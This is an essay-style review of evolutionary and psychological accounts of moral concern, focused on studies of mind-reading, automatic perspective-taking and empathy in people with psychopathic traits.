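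Much of the evidence comes from comparisons between children and chimpanzees. When two chimpanzees had to pull in a board together, they often managed it if there was food at each end. If the food was in one pile, the dominant animal tended to take it all, and the other lost interest in cooperating. Three-year-old children cooperated readily either way. They also shared food more equally when they had worked together to get it than when they had worked side by side or not at all. Young children, unlike chimpanzees, help a partner more readily during a joint task than outside one. These results fit the hypothesis, although the behaviour of children today can't establish what happened to their ancestors hundreds of thousands of years ago.

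Hunting together also requires some mind-reading, since each partner has to know that the other is committed to the same plan. If Tomasello and colleagues are right, needing to hunt together made human beings both better at understanding one another and more inclined to help one another. Understanding and concern could then occur together in most people without either producing the other. A person in whom only one of the two developed normally would be easier to explain on this view than on the view that understanding produces concern.

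Dependence doesn't always favour helping. Tomasello and colleagues admit that everyone would prefer somebody else to do the saving when a useful partner is in trouble. A creature that needs others can also exploit them. In *Is it good to be bad?*, Ene, Wong and Salali review the theory that psychopathy evolved as a strategy for exploiting others. The strategy succeeds only while it is rare, because cheats do badly once people look out for them or once they mostly meet other cheats. The rarity of psychopathy fits the theory, and so do studies in which people with psychopathic traits cooperate less in economic games. But the theory assumes a distinct type of person, whereas the traits vary by degree and develop through many genetic and environmental influences. Ene and colleagues therefore doubt that it is enough to explain psychopathy.

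### When the partner stops being useful

If a hunter loses the use of his legs and can't contribute in any other way, his partners' stake in him falls to zero. He would benefit from food as much as ever, but according to the model his partners no longer gain by feeding him. Some animals behave similarly. When *Megaponera* ants are injured in raids on termites, their colony mates don't help those that are too old. The psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides called the human version of the problem the Banker's Paradox, because the people who most need help are often the worst credit risks.

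The stake also falls when a partner is easy to replace. In Barclay's model, a partner who brings in a net gain of 2 per round and will stay for two more rounds on average is worth 4. If he is in danger and giving up 1 to help him would raise his chance of surviving by 40 percentage points, the help is worth 1.6, so the helper gains. But a 50% chance of finding an equally good replacement reduces the value of the help to 0.8, which is less than the helper gives up. If other people are watching and will shun anyone who abandons a partner, having other possible partners usually makes helping more worthwhile, because the helper gains by impressing them. So a society in which people can easily change partners might have more public generosity and less help that nobody sees.

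The model allows for help in secret, which Hobbes's man has little reason to give. But it matters what the helper is trying to protect. Barclay reports experiments, run with Pleasant, in which people could anonymously help a partner who had cooperated with them. They would pay to keep the partner in the game, but they weren't particularly willing to pay just to increase his earnings. They valued having him there more than his doing well, much as a farmer might look after an ox because he needs its work.

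Friendship seems to be different, since people don't normally drop a friend who falls ill and would think badly of anyone who did. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* suggests why selection might have favoured this, using a game in which a lucky player gets 3 and an unlucky one gets 0. If only one player is lucky, that player can share, which leaves both with 2. Sharing leaves the lucky player worse off once the luck is known. But if each player has an even chance of being lucky, two who never share will average 1.5, and two who are committed to sharing will average 1.75. People therefore do better if they find a friend who will help even at a loss, and if they are someone others would choose for the same reason. Someone who actually cares about her friends is a safer choice than someone who will recalculate when the time comes. If people can tell the difference at least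 some of the time, needing friends could lead to concern that lasts even when those friends are no longer useful.

### Attachment and the need to belong

The British psychiatrist John Bowlby argued that infants need a particular person as well as what others provide. When a baby is frightened or in pain, it tries to get close to its caregiver, and once it feels safe it goes back to exploring. Bowlby thought this *attachment* evolved because it kept infants safe, and wasn't a by-product of being fed. Harry Harlow's experiments supported him: infant monkeys spent most of their time clinging to a dummy mother covered in cloth, even when a bare wire one gave the milk.

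Adults have a matching tendency to give care. *ARRMA*, a paper about how pairs of people affect each other's behaviour, describes how this tendency might be reinforced. An infant's cry is unpleasant to adults, so they look for what is wrong and soothe the child. The crying stops, which rewards the adult, and the child learns that crying brings comfort. This is a clear case of coupling, but it can't fully explain parental care, since parents also get up in the night to check on quiet babies.

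In 1995, the psychologists Roy Baumeister and Mark Leary proposed that people of all ages have a *need to belong*, which they satisfy through frequent and mostly pleasant contact with a few people in lasting relationships of mutual care. People form such bonds easily and are reluctant to break them, even when the bonds bring no practical benefit. But wanting to belong isn't the same as caring about others, since a lonely man may long for a woman to love him without thinking much about her welfare.

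Concern might still grow out of these needs through learning. A small boy depends on his mother for comfort, so he pays close attention to her moods. When she is hurt or upset, things usually get worse for him too. When he brings her a toy, she smiles and hugs him. At first he may want her to be happy because of the comfort and affection he gets, but with enough repetition he may come to want her happiness in itself. John Stuart Mill described a similar change in people who first want money for what it buys and end up wanting it for its own sake. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gives inborn social drives a central place in his account of human kindness.

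If this story is right, people who were badly cared for, or who never much wanted closeness, will tend to have less concern for others. Ene and colleagues cite a study by Beaver and others that followed infants with an easy temperament. Those with insensitive parents had the highest risk of affective psychopathic traits in adolescence, and those with sensitive parents had the lowest. This is only a correlation, and parents also pass on genes, which account for roughly 40 to 60% of the variation in psychopathy in the studies that Ene and colleagues review. It is also hard to explain by learning why helping appears so early. Tomasello and colleagues report that 14-month-old infants will fetch things that adults can't reach. Infants may learn this from a year of being looked after. Or, as Nichols would expect, the tendency to help may be there from the start, and experience may mainly affect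 how strong it becomes and whom they help.

### Why concern evolved and what moves people now

People like sweet food because ancestors who liked it got more calories. But people usually eat a peach because they like the taste, and may do so even when they want fewer calories. Biologists call the first kind of explanation, about why a trait evolved, *ultimate* and the second, about what produces the behaviour, *proximate*. The stake model is an ultimate explanation. *Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies* likewise treats interdependence between organisms in general as an ultimate explanation, which leaves open which mechanisms produce the behaviour.

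According to *Measuring perceived fitness interdependence between humans and non-humans*, people can't know for certain how much their own fitness depends on someone else's, and researchers treat feelings such as closeness and oneness as the cues people rely on instead. A woman who feels close to her sick neighbour may simply want him to get better for his own sake, even if she has that wish because her ancestors needed their neighbours.

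Hobbes and Gauthier appeal to what a person stands to gain now, and good behaviour that depends on a gain should stop when the gain does. By contrast, a motive that evolved because people needed one another could continue when they don't, just as a taste for sugar continues in people who have plenty to eat.

### Strangers, animals and future generations

People often care about those they don't need. *Group Formation and the Evolution of Human Social Organization* reports that when people in experiments can give money to an anonymous stranger who can't repay them, they give away an average of 28% of the money, and 63% give something. Some may give because they think it is expected of them. But it would be hard to claim that nobody ever helps a stranger out of concern, and if some do, then people can feel concern for someone they don't currently need.

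Kindness to strangers may have an evolutionary explanation that fits the needs view. Tomasello and colleagues describe one, which some researchers call the Big Mistake Hypothesis. Our ancestors lived in small groups, where nearly everyone they met was a relative or a possible partner, so a tendency to help whoever was nearby would have served them well. According to the hypothesis, people still have this tendency in cities full of strangers. Tomasello and colleagues prefer to emphasise interdependence, first between partners and then within whole groups. This could explain kindness to strangers in one's own group, but it doesn't so easily explain kindness to foreigners.

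Replies like this could explain anything. If people care about those they need, that supports the theory, and if they care about people they don't need, that is a mistake of evolution. To avoid this, the theory has to predict which strangers people will care about. Concern should increase with signs of closeness or a shared fate, such as a familiar accent or a flood that threatens both houses, and be weak without them. Smith's European, who sleeps soundly after hearing about an earthquake in China, behaves roughly as this predicts. So do people who donate to rescue one child with a name and a photograph but not thousands without them. However, other theories predict the same behavior, including the theory that people care more when it is easier to imagine what someone feels.

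Animals only partly fit the idea that concern grows out of needing others. Pets give company, and owners feel close to them. A rider may need her horse and also love it. But people need pigs for meat, and that need gives them a reason to kill the animals. Anyone who objects to factory farms is putting the animals' welfare ahead of that need. Perhaps a pig's squeal sets off a response that evolved for the cries of children. That could explain why people feel sorry for a pig in front of them, but it is a less convincing explanation of why someone who has never visited a farm gives up bacon after reading an argument.

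Concern for people who will live five hundred years from now is even harder to explain. They can't help us, resent us or cry where we can hear them. Natural selection could favour some care for one's own descendants, but that gives no particular reason to expect care for everybody else's. People who worry about future generations probably came to do so by reasoning that future people will suffer as we do, and that when they live makes no difference to how bad their suffering is. This reasoning could have extended a concern that began with people nearby, rather than creating concern from nothing. If so, someone who had never cared about anyone could follow the same reasoning without being moved.

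### Care for one's own sake and care for another's

Even if concern grew out of need, it could still be moral concern, though a critic might call it self-interest in disguise. How a motive arose doesn't determine what it is now. A man may take up gardening to please his wife and still love his roses twenty years after her death. The critic would be right about a man who stops visiting his sister when she can't pay his rent.

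In an appendix to the *Enquiry*, Hume describes a mother who ruins her health nursing her sick child and then dies of grief when the child dies, although she is now free of the work. It is hard to see what she could have been trying to gain for herself. The child's survival would have spared her the grief, but she grieves because she already cared whether he lived. Feeling better when a loved one recovers doesn't show that a person wanted the recovery for the sake of the feeling.

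The example is less decisive about affiliative need, because the mother has also lost her child's company. A better test would make her choose between his welfare and being close to him. In the biblical story, two women claim the same baby, and King Solomon offers to cut it in half. The real mother gives up her claim to save the baby's life, even though the other woman will keep him. If she had wanted only to be close to him, she would have gained nothing by giving him up. The participants in Pleasant and Barclay's experiments, who paid to keep a partner but not to make him richer, didn't show this kind of concern. But they had only just met through a game, so the result is weak evidence about parents or old friends.

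The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson argued in *Unto Others* (1998) that natural selection would probably have given parents a direct desire for their children's welfare. A parent who helped only to relieve her own distress would fail to help whenever she didn't feel distressed enough or found an easier way to feel better. The philosopher Stephen Stich replied that selection could have made a selfish parent just as reliable by giving her an unshakeable belief that looking after the child was best for herself, in which case selection would not have favored either kind of parent.

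## Tests of mind-reading in people with psychopathic traits

The argument from sociopathy depends on there being people like Shock Richie, who seem to understand others well but don't care about them. But con men can seem better at reading minds than they are. They are more likely to boast about the tricks that worked, and a trick can work without much insight. Someone who sends the same fraudulent email to a million people needs to fool only a few. When Nichols described psychopathic adults as good at taking perspectives, he relied on a handful of tests from the 1990s. Psychologists have run many more since then.

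### What the tests ask people to do

False-belief tasks for children, such as the one about Maxi's chocolate, are too easy for most adults, so researchers give them harder stories. A participant may have to explain why a character said something untrue, or notice that a guest has mocked a painting without knowing that her host painted it. For the hardest questions, participants must work out what one character thinks another thinks or feels.

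Even these stories can miss a problem. If nearly everyone answers nearly every question correctly, the scores can't separate good mind-readers from mediocre ones. An intelligent adult can also work through a story like a logic puzzle, taking more time than a conversation would allow. Harder questions can reveal difficulties that easier ones miss. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* (Chang, Tillem et al., 2021) describes a study in which adults with psychopathy could tell whether a cartoon character loved an object, but had trouble telling whether he loved the same object as someone else did.

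The Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test is probably the most popular alternative. Flórez, Ferrer and colleagues (2022) used a version of it in *The Influence of Psychopathy on Incarcerated Inmates' Cognitive Empathy*, in which people look at 36 black-and-white photographs of eyes and choose which of four adjectives best describes each person's state of mind. But someone can do well by recognising expressions and knowing what the adjectives mean. The photographs come with no story, so test-takers don't have to work out what the person believes or why she feels as she does.

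The Eyes test meets neither of the conditions that the psychologists François Quesque and Yves Rossetti proposed in 2020 for a real test of theory of mind. Such a test should require people to think about someone's mental state in order to answer, and to keep that state apart from their own.

Film-based tests do better. Gillespie and Abu-Akel's *Psychopathic meanness is associated with fewer over-mentalizing errors* (2025) used a 15-minute film in which four friends meet for dinner, flirt, make ironic remarks and insult one another. The film stops 45 times for a question about what a character is thinking or feeling. Wrong answers are informative too, because some read too much into a remark ("over-mentalizing") and others too little. However, viewers also have to concentrate and remember what has happened. Chang and colleagues add that the dinner party is white and middle-class, so some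 participants may do badly because they don't know that group's manners.

Participants in all these tests are told to think about someone's mind. A person who could do this when asked, but rarely bothered to otherwise, would get a high score.

### A small average deficit

Song and colleagues combined 142 results from 42 studies with 7,463 participants. They left out studies in which people only named basic emotions, such as fear, from a face, because they regard recognising emotions as a separate ability from theory of mind. An earlier meta-analysis had found that people with psychopathic traits are worse at recognising emotions. People with more psychopathic traits also did slightly worse on the theory-of-mind tests. The pooled correlation was −0.126, where 0 means no relation and −1 means a perfect inverse relation.

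A correlation of −0.126 is small. In two groups of equal size, one high in psychopathic traits and one low, the high group's average mind-reading score would be about a quarter of a standard deviation below the low group's, and the two sets of scores would overlap by about 90%. With one person picked at random from each group, the one with fewer psychopathic traits would score higher about 57% of the time. About 40% of the high group would score above the low group's average. If the relation is the same at every level of the traits, even someone in the 99th percentile, where Richie scored, would have roughly a 38% chance of being better than average at mind-reading.

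| Results included | Pooled correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.126 | −0.168 to −0.083 |
| Community samples | −0.170 | −0.218 to −0.123 |
| Prison, forensic and psychiatric samples | −0.107 | −0.237 to 0.023 |
| Interpersonal-affective traits | −0.130 | −0.191 to −0.069 |
| Impulsive-antisocial traits | −0.112 | −0.192 to −0.033 |
| Tests about thoughts and beliefs | −0.146 | −0.236 to −0.056 |
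| Tests about feelings | −0.118 | −0.163 to −0.071 |
| Tests that meet both conditions | −0.112 | −0.179 to −0.045 |
| Tests that fail at least one | −0.135 | −0.188 to −0.081 |

The deficit was larger for the interpersonal-affective traits than for the impulsive-antisocial ones, by a tiny but statistically significant amount. Still, this fits poorly with the popular image of psychopaths as experts at reading other people, because the interpersonal-affective traits include charm and manipulation. Song and colleagues suggest that psychopathic people may manipulate others by relying on assumptions about them, or on crude flattery, without really understanding them.

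The prison, forensic and psychiatric samples come closest to people like Richie, but the estimate for them is so imprecise that it is consistent with no deficit. It didn't differ significantly from the estimate for the general public.

The pooled results don't show psychopaths doing worse on questions about feelings than on questions about beliefs, as they should if they misread people because they lack certain feelings themselves. This is weak evidence against the claim that they understand others only superficially, because the tests combine all kinds of feelings, and a man who has never felt fear might misjudge fear but recognise boredom well.

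The true association could be stronger than −0.126, since unreliable tests make correlations look weaker than they are. When Song and colleagues adjusted for studies that seemed to be missing from the literature, they got −0.164. But the association would have to be much stronger to explain why people with psychopathy care so little. The meta-analyses that Song and colleagues cite for comparison found correlations of around 0.5 for schizophrenia, 0.28 for depression and 0.21 for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. Depression therefore goes with a larger deficit than psychopathic traits do, even though depressed people aren't generally considered callous.

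### Why some researchers find no deficit

Chang and colleagues went through much of the same literature, noting which studies had found a difference, and came to another conclusion. They argue that people with psychopathy have no trouble working out what others think, and have trouble working out what others feel only when the task is complicated.

Counting how many studies found a significant result is unreliable when the studies are small. Song and colleagues calculated that a study would need about 388 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of −0.126. The typical study had only about a 22% chance. Most studies would therefore find nothing significant even if the deficit were real, and a reviewer using this method would conclude that mind-reading was intact.

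Flórez and colleagues, for example, tested 204 inmates of a Spanish prison using the Eyes test and two clinical rating scales for psychopathy, one of them the PCL-R. Neither scale was clearly linked to scores on the Eyes test. Inmates with a more impulsive and irresponsible lifestyle did slightly better on the test, but this result disappeared once the researchers accounted for age, because younger inmates had higher scores.

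Flórez and colleagues concluded that psychopathy neither improves nor worsens cognitive empathy, but their results don't support so strong a conclusion. With 204 people, they could have ruled out a large deficit but could easily have missed one as small as the pooled estimate. They also used only the Eyes test. Song and colleagues included this study in their meta-analysis, so it isn't separate evidence against the pooled estimate.

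Still, null results like this one count against the idea that psychopaths are blind to other minds. A study of 110 adults by Lockwood and colleagues (2013), summarised in *The relationship between psychopathy and autism*, also counts against it. People with more psychopathic traits were less affected by others' emotions but no worse at taking their perspective.

### Taking a perspective without being asked

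The studies so far measure what people can do when asked. *Psychopaths fail to automatically take the perspective of others* (Drayton, Santos and Baskin-Sommers, 2018) examined whether 106 prisoners considered another point of view without being asked.

They used a task that Dana Samson and colleagues introduced in 2010. A participant sees a picture of a room with a human figure, or avatar, standing in the middle and facing one wall. There are dots on the walls. If two are in front of the avatar and one is behind it, the participant sees three dots, but the avatar could see only two.

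On some trials, which test deliberate perspective-taking, the participant has to judge how many dots the *avatar* can see. When the avatar can see only two of the dots, the participant's own view of all of them interferes, so people are slower and make more mistakes than when all the dots are in front of the avatar.

On other trials, the participant has to judge how many dots he himself can see, so he could ignore the avatar. Yet most people take longer to say "three" when the avatar can see only two. The usual explanation is that they work out what the avatar sees without meaning to, and this interferes with their own answer.

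Drayton and colleagues matched the avatar to each prisoner's sex and race. Prisoners with high psychopathy scores did about as well as the others when asked about the avatar's view. But when they were asked about their own view, the avatar slowed them down less than it slowed the others. Prisoners who were slowed down less also tended to have more assault charges. Drayton and colleagues concluded that psychopathic people can take another's perspective but are less likely to do so automatically.

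*Thinking about Others' Minds*, a study of boys with conduct problems and callous-unemotional traits, describes the idea that people with psychopathy take another's perspective when it helps them reach a goal and ignore it when it doesn't. This could explain how someone can be a skilled con man and a careless friend. He has to think about what people believe to cheat them, but he has no particular reason to wonder why his sister has gone quiet at dinner.

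Questionnaires about young people partly fit this. Chang and colleagues report that young people with callous-unemotional traits describe their own understanding of others as normal or only slightly poor, while their parents and teachers rate it considerably lower. Parents and teachers see how a child behaves when nobody is testing him, but they may also be judging how kind he is, because they can't easily tell whether he failed to notice that a friend was upset or noticed and didn't care.

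### Is the avatar task about minds?

The most common objection is that the avatar works like an arrow. It faces one wall, so it draws the participant's attention to the dots there. He counts those first and then needs extra time to include the dot behind the avatar. He could do this without considering what the avatar sees. In 2014, Idalmis Santiesteban and colleagues replaced the avatar with an arrow and found a similar effect.

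If that is the whole explanation, the prisoners with high psychopathy scores were less easily distracted by a pointer, and we would learn little from this about how they think of other people. Chang and colleagues, who include one of the researchers behind the original study, connect the result with a known, broader difficulty that psychopathic people have in attending to several streams of information at once. The difficulty is an advantage in this task, because the prisoner had to count the dots he himself could see, and he did so with less interference.

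*Does altercentric interference rely on mentalizing?* discusses evidence on both sides. Nielsen and colleagues found interference with a human figure, an arrow and a two-coloured block. The interference was strongest with the human figure, and it was greater in people who described themselves as empathetic and good at taking perspectives only when the figure was human. In another experiment, White participants spontaneously took the perspective of a White avatar more often than that of a Black one. The avatar's direction alone wouldn't explain this difference, so something social seems to affect the result. However, *Visual perspective taking is not automatic in a simplified Dot task* reports evidence from children, adults and people who had recently gained their sight that this kind of perspective-taking isn't automatic. The task probably measures both attention to direction and attention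 to people, and nobody knows which was weaker in the prisoners.

The experiment with White and Black avatars also raises the possibility that weak automatic perspective-taking results from not caring about others, since people may track someone's view more readily when they feel some connection to him. Drayton and colleagues suggest that ignoring other people's perspectives may protect psychopathic people from the emotional consequences of what they do. Both explanations could be true, and a single test can't tell them apart.

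*Confusing my viewpoint with his* (Bigot, Tiberi and colleagues, 2023) is the closest thing to a replication, but it used a different group and a harder visual task. It compared 21 patients in secure hospitals who had antisocial personality disorder with 19 people from the community. When the two viewpoints conflicted, the patients made errors on 19% of trials and the comparison group on 4%. The patients seemed to mix up the two views, and were not significantly more focused on their own. The prisoners with high psychopathy scores, by contrast, had kept the avatar's view from interfering with their own. Since most people with antisocial personality disorder aren't psychopaths, both results may be right. But the finding that psychopathic people lack automatic perspective-taking still rests mainly on one experiment.

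### A study whose scores may be reversed

Gillespie and Abu-Akel's results seem to support the image of the psychopath as an expert reader of minds. They gave the film test and the Triarchic Psychopathy Measure to 92 healthy adults, most of them women and most around 20 years old. Participants who scored higher for meanness, the scale closest to a lack of concern, made fewer mistakes on the film test. With gender, IQ and autistic traits taken into account, an increase of one standard deviation in meanness went with about 1.7 fewer errors, compared with an average of 10.6 errors per person. The link was clear for questions about thoughts but not for those about feelings, and meaner participants were less likely to read too much into what they saw.

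However, the meanness scores are hard to believe. The volunteers averaged 44 out of a possible 57, and at least one scored 57. If the scores are accurate, these young people were extraordinarily callous and also timid, since they averaged only 26 out of 57 for boldness.

Gillespie and Abu-Akel acknowledge that their average scores are higher than those in other Western community samples, but they consider them similar to the averages in one study by Weidacker and colleagues, which were 49.3 for boldness, 35.8 for meanness and 36.0 for disinhibition. The match is poor, because that boldness average is nearly twice theirs. Weidacker and colleagues may also have scored each answer from 1 to 4 instead of from 0 to 3, which would add one point per item. Gillespie and Abu-Akel can't have done this, because one of their participants scored 4 for disinhibition, and the lowest possible score would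 then have been 20.

The averages look much more alike on the assumption that Gillespie and Abu-Akel's scores run backwards, so that a high score means *less* of the trait:

| Scale | Reported average | Average if reversed | Weidacker and colleagues, minus one point per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boldness | 26.1 | 30.9 | 30.3 |
| Meanness | 44.0 | 13.0 | 16.8 |
| Disinhibition | 40.8 | 19.2 | 16.0 |

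This doesn't prove that the scores are reversed, but if they are, meaner people made more errors, as the meta-analysis would lead one to expect. The raw data, which are available on request, would settle the matter. Until someone has checked them, the study shouldn't count as evidence that callous people are better at reading minds.

### Seeing less feeling in others

A person could be good at working out what others feel and still underestimate how much they can feel. In *Distortions of mind perception in psychopathology* (2011), Kurt Gray, Adrianna Jenkins and colleagues examined this using the two dimensions of perceived mind from the earlier survey of babies, robots and God. They studied people with varying levels of psychopathic traits, not diagnosed psychopaths. People with more of these traits attributed less capacity for experience, such as pain, fear and pleasure, to adults, children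 and animals.

This finding helps defend the view that seeing another's mind produces concern. If psychopathic people believe that others feel less, they may care less partly for that reason, so they aren't clear examples of people who see suffering and don't care.

But the influence could also run the other way. Someone who has hurt people, or who finds their distress boring, may prefer to believe that those people feel little. Slaughterhouse workers and soldiers have the same motive, and they needn't be psychopaths. A rating of how much a child can feel may also express an attitude more than a belief. A man may give a low rating because he thinks children make a fuss about nothing, and still know which threat will frighten his own son most.

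Researchers could test whether psychopathic people underestimate suffering by asking them to predict how much pain particular people will report. The size of any error would matter a great deal, because a man who thinks his victim's agony is 10% milder than it is still believes that she is in agony.

### How well do sociopaths understand others?

Sociopaths, like everyone else, understand other people imperfectly. The premise that their understanding is perfect can be weakened in different ways, and the argument against tracing moral concern to perspective-taking doesn't require every weaker version to be true.

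There is good evidence that people with psychopathic traits can take another's perspective. They do so in most studies that instruct them to, and their average deficit is so small that many of them must be better at it than most people. If some of these capable people lack concern for others, they are a counterexample to the claim that perspective-taking always brings concern with it. The tests in this section don't establish that any of them lack concern, because the tests measure how well people understand others, not how they treat them.

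It is doubtful whether people with psychopathic traits take others' perspectives *unprompted* as much as other people do. If they don't, someone who believes that understanding produces concern could say that concern develops through years of habitually noticing how others feel, and that an occasional effort to con someone isn't enough. This reply is reasonable, but it implies that children who are poor at understanding others should tend to grow up callous. In one long-term study that Chang and colleagues describe, how well children understood other people's thoughts at four and a half did not predict their callous-unemotional traits at ten. However, that study tested the children's ability, not how often they used it.

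People with psychopathic traits are slightly less accurate than average on these tests, but the tests use strangers in photographs, stories and films. A man with these traits who has lived with a woman for ten years may know what will humiliate her better than his score on the Eyes test would suggest, or he may misread her in ways that a test based on a film about a dinner party would not reveal. To find out, researchers would have to compare what he believes she feels with what she says she feels.

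## Tests of emotional response, effort and moral judgement in psychopathy

PsyPost's *Psychopathic traits are linked to a lack of physical and emotional connection* describes a study that compared what people believed a conversation partner was feeling with what the partner actually felt. Friends and couples judged each other's feelings more accurately than strangers did, and people with more psychopathic traits were as accurate as anyone else. But people who scored high for self-centred impulsivity were less likely to feel what their partner was feeling. Many researchers think the main fault in psychopathy is in the response to other people's feelings. The psychologist James Blair has developed this idea in the most detail.

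### Blair: learning from other people's distress

Blair (2007), in *The amygdala and ventromedial prefrontal cortex in morality and psychopathy*, asks why we care whether anyone else is hurt. His answer is a causal chain that begins in childhood:

1. Healthy children are disposed to find other people's fear and sadness unpleasant.
2. When a boy pushes his sister off a chair and she cries, her distress punishes him, much as a burn would punish him for touching the stove.
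3. The amygdala, a structure deep in the brain that attaches good and bad feelings to things, links pushing with that unpleasantness.
4. The next time he thinks of pushing her, the amygdala passes on what to expect to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that represents how good or bad an outcome would be. He holds back.

Blair argues that in psychopathy the sister's crying has too little effect on the boy, so he learns that pushing gets him the chair but doesn't learn to avoid pushing. If hurting others doesn't feel bad to people with psychopathy, they can treat it as a way to get what they want, which would explain why they are prone to planned aggression, such as mugging, as well as the explosive kind.

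People with psychopathy show weaker bodily reactions to others' distress, recognise fear and sadness less well, and respond less to their parents' attempts to socialise them. Among healthy children, the less fearful ones tend to develop weaker consciences. Blair doubts that abuse or neglect is the basic cause of psychopathy, because such stress tends to make the amygdala more reactive to threats, whereas researchers find it less reactive in psychopathy. He also cites a study of about 3,500 pairs of twins that estimated the heritability of callous-unemotional traits at 67%.

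On Blair's account, psychopathy is mainly a missing link between another person's distress and one's own discomfort. The boy doesn't need to work out how things look to his sister, as long as he finds her crying unpleasant. Blair reports that people with psychopathy can judge what someone is thinking or feeling from the eyes alone, so a general failure to read others is unlikely. They do have trouble recognising fear, which defenders of perspective-taking could cite, since nobody can react to fear he hasn't noticed. But the amygdala also influences what people pay attention to, and a person may miss fear in a face partly because it doesn't matter to him.

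It is less clear which step fails. People with psychopathy are also poor at learning to expect unpleasant events that have nothing to do with anyone else's feelings. A boy could hate the sound of his sister's crying and still fail to connect it with pushing her. His problem would then be with learning from punishment in general, including the punishment of hearing someone else's distress.

Even if Blair is right, the chain does not fully explain moral concern. It explains why a child stops pushing his sister, but not why he would comfort her when someone else has pushed her, or why he would still mind her distress when he could no longer hear it. He could learn to leave her alone just as he learns to avoid a hot stove. To explain concern for her sake, Blair would need something like Nichols's Concern Mechanism, or an account of how the aversion gradually turns into a wish that she fare well.

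The account is about development, so evidence from children matters. In *Feeling, caring, knowing*, Jones, Happé and colleagues (2010) tested boys aged 9 to 16. Of these, 21 had both conduct problems and callous-unemotional traits, 23 had conduct problems without the callous traits, and 31 had neither. The boys read stories in which they hurt another child, and rated how much they would care about making him feel bad. They also answered questions about their own emotions, such as how guilty they would feel if they made fun of a quiet girl and she cried. The researchers tested their mind-reading with a story like the one about Maxi's chocolate, adding a question about where one child thinks another will look.

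The callous boys said they would feel less fear and care less about their victims than boys who were neither callous nor badly behaved, but they did not do significantly worse at mind-reading. The boys who behaved badly but weren't callous resembled the comparison group on all of these measures, so bad behaviour alone doesn't account for the indifference. However, teachers had sorted the boys partly by how callous they seemed, so it is unsurprising that the callous group cared less. And 21 boys are far too few to detect a mind-reading deficit as small as the one Song and colleagues found in their meta-analysis.

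### Imagining pain to oneself and to someone else

Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, found evidence against the idea that people with psychopathy are indifferent to others' pain because pain in general means little to them. They scanned 121 men in a medium-security North American prison. On the PCL-R, 37 of the men scored 30 or more, 44 scored between 21 and 29, and 40 scored 20 or less. The men saw pictures of hands and feet, some in painful situations, such as a finger caught in a door, and some in similar but harmless ones. Before each block of pictures, the researchers told them to imagine that these things were happening either to them or to someone else.

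When the most psychopathic prisoners imagined the injuries happening to themselves, the brain regions that usually respond to pain responded strongly. Two of these, the anterior insula and the midcingulate cortex, were more active than in the least psychopathic prisoners, which surprised the researchers. When the most psychopathic prisoners imagined the same injuries happening to someone else, their insula responded less than that of the least psychopathic group. Across all 121 men, higher scores for interpersonal-affective traits were associated with less activity in both the insula (r = −0.27) and the amygdala (r = −0.26), though each correlation accounts for only about 7% of the variation between prisoners.

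Pearce's comparison with bats therefore fits these men badly, at least for physical pain. They know what it is like to catch a finger in a door, and imagining it affects them. But the response didn't carry over when the finger was somebody else's, although Smith would expect it to.

Decety and colleagues also found that when the most psychopathic men imagined others in pain, they showed more activity in the ventral striatum, a region that responds when people expect a reward. The activity was greater in those with stronger interpersonal-affective traits (r = 0.21). The men may have enjoyed the pictures, but activity in this region isn't enough to establish that, and the researchers didn't ask them.

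The instruction also required only minimal perspective-taking. "Someone else" had no name or face, and each picture lasted 1.4 seconds. The researchers asked the men afterwards whether they had followed the instructions, but a man who had barely tried to picture anyone could have said yes. A weak response might therefore reflect a lack of effort as much as a lack of feeling.

### Being told to empathize

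A Dutch experiment by Harma Meffert and colleagues, also from 2013, looked at effort more directly. They scanned the brains of 18 criminal offenders with psychopathy in Groningen and compared them with 26 other people. Medical Xpress' *Brain research shows psychopathic criminals do not lack empathy* (2013) describes the procedure. The participants watched short films of one hand touching another in a loving, painful, rejecting or neutral way. They were told to watch the clips first as they would a favourite film, and then again while empathizing with one of the actors and trying to feel what that person felt. Finally, the researchers did similar things to the participants' own hands, including slapping them, to find out which brain regions responded to their own experience.

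During the first viewing, the offenders showed less activity than the comparison group in the brain regions involved in their own actions, sensations and emotions. During the second, most of the difference disappeared.

This seems to conflict with the results from the American prison, where psychopathic men did not respond normally when told to think of another person, but the instructions were different. The American prisoners had to imagine an injury happening to someone, which they could do without emotion, while the Dutch offenders had to try to *feel* what a person they could see was feeling. So psychopathic people may be able to share another person's feeling when asked to, even though picturing that person's situation isn't enough to trigger it.

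*Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy* describes a similar test that used unpleasant pictures instead of films. Participants either just watched the pictures or tried to strengthen their emotional response to them. The researchers predicted that psychopathic people who tried would respond as strongly as other people who just watched, and their subtitle, "all you have to do is ask", sums up their conclusion.

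The Dutch result is uncertain for several reasons. The instructed viewing always came second, so the gap may have shrunk because the comparison group responded less to clips they had already seen. With 18 offenders, a moderate difference could remain without being statistically significant. Because the main evidence is brain activity, Chang and colleagues call the conclusion that psychopathic people can work out others' feelings but don't do so spontaneously "somewhat speculative".

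Some other scans don't show the weak response either. In *Aberrant motor contagion of emotions in psychopathy and high-functioning autism*, brain regions for movement and touch responded less to nearly all emotional expressions in 19 offenders with high psychopathic traits than in other men. But *Brain Basis of Psychopathy in Criminal Offenders and General Population* reports that violent scenes produced more brain activity, including in the insula, in psychopathic offenders than in healthy people. *Psychopathic traits modulate functional connectivity during pain perception and perspective-taking* reports that women prisoners' psychopathy scores were not significantly related to the strength of the response anywhere in the brain, but were related to how regions worked together.

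### Ability and propensity

Christian Keysers and Valeria Gazzola, who worked with Meffert, use her results to distinguish the ability to empathize when trying to from the propensity to empathize unprompted. Gazzola suggests that psychopathy combines normal ability with low propensity, and both expect propensity to predict better than ability whether someone will make a sacrifice to help another person.

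This pattern in shared feeling matches the one Drayton and colleagues reported for perspective-taking among prisoners. According to Medical Xpress, researchers have not yet established whether psychopathic people switch their empathy on and off to suit the situation.

Someone who thinks that understanding produces concern can argue that concern requires a habit of sharing others' feelings, not just the ability, as she could argue about perspective-taking. The University of Groningen (2013) similarly suggested that treatment might focus less on building a capacity for empathy and more on getting patients to use the one they have. But here too, psychopathic people may lack the habit because they have no interest in how others feel.

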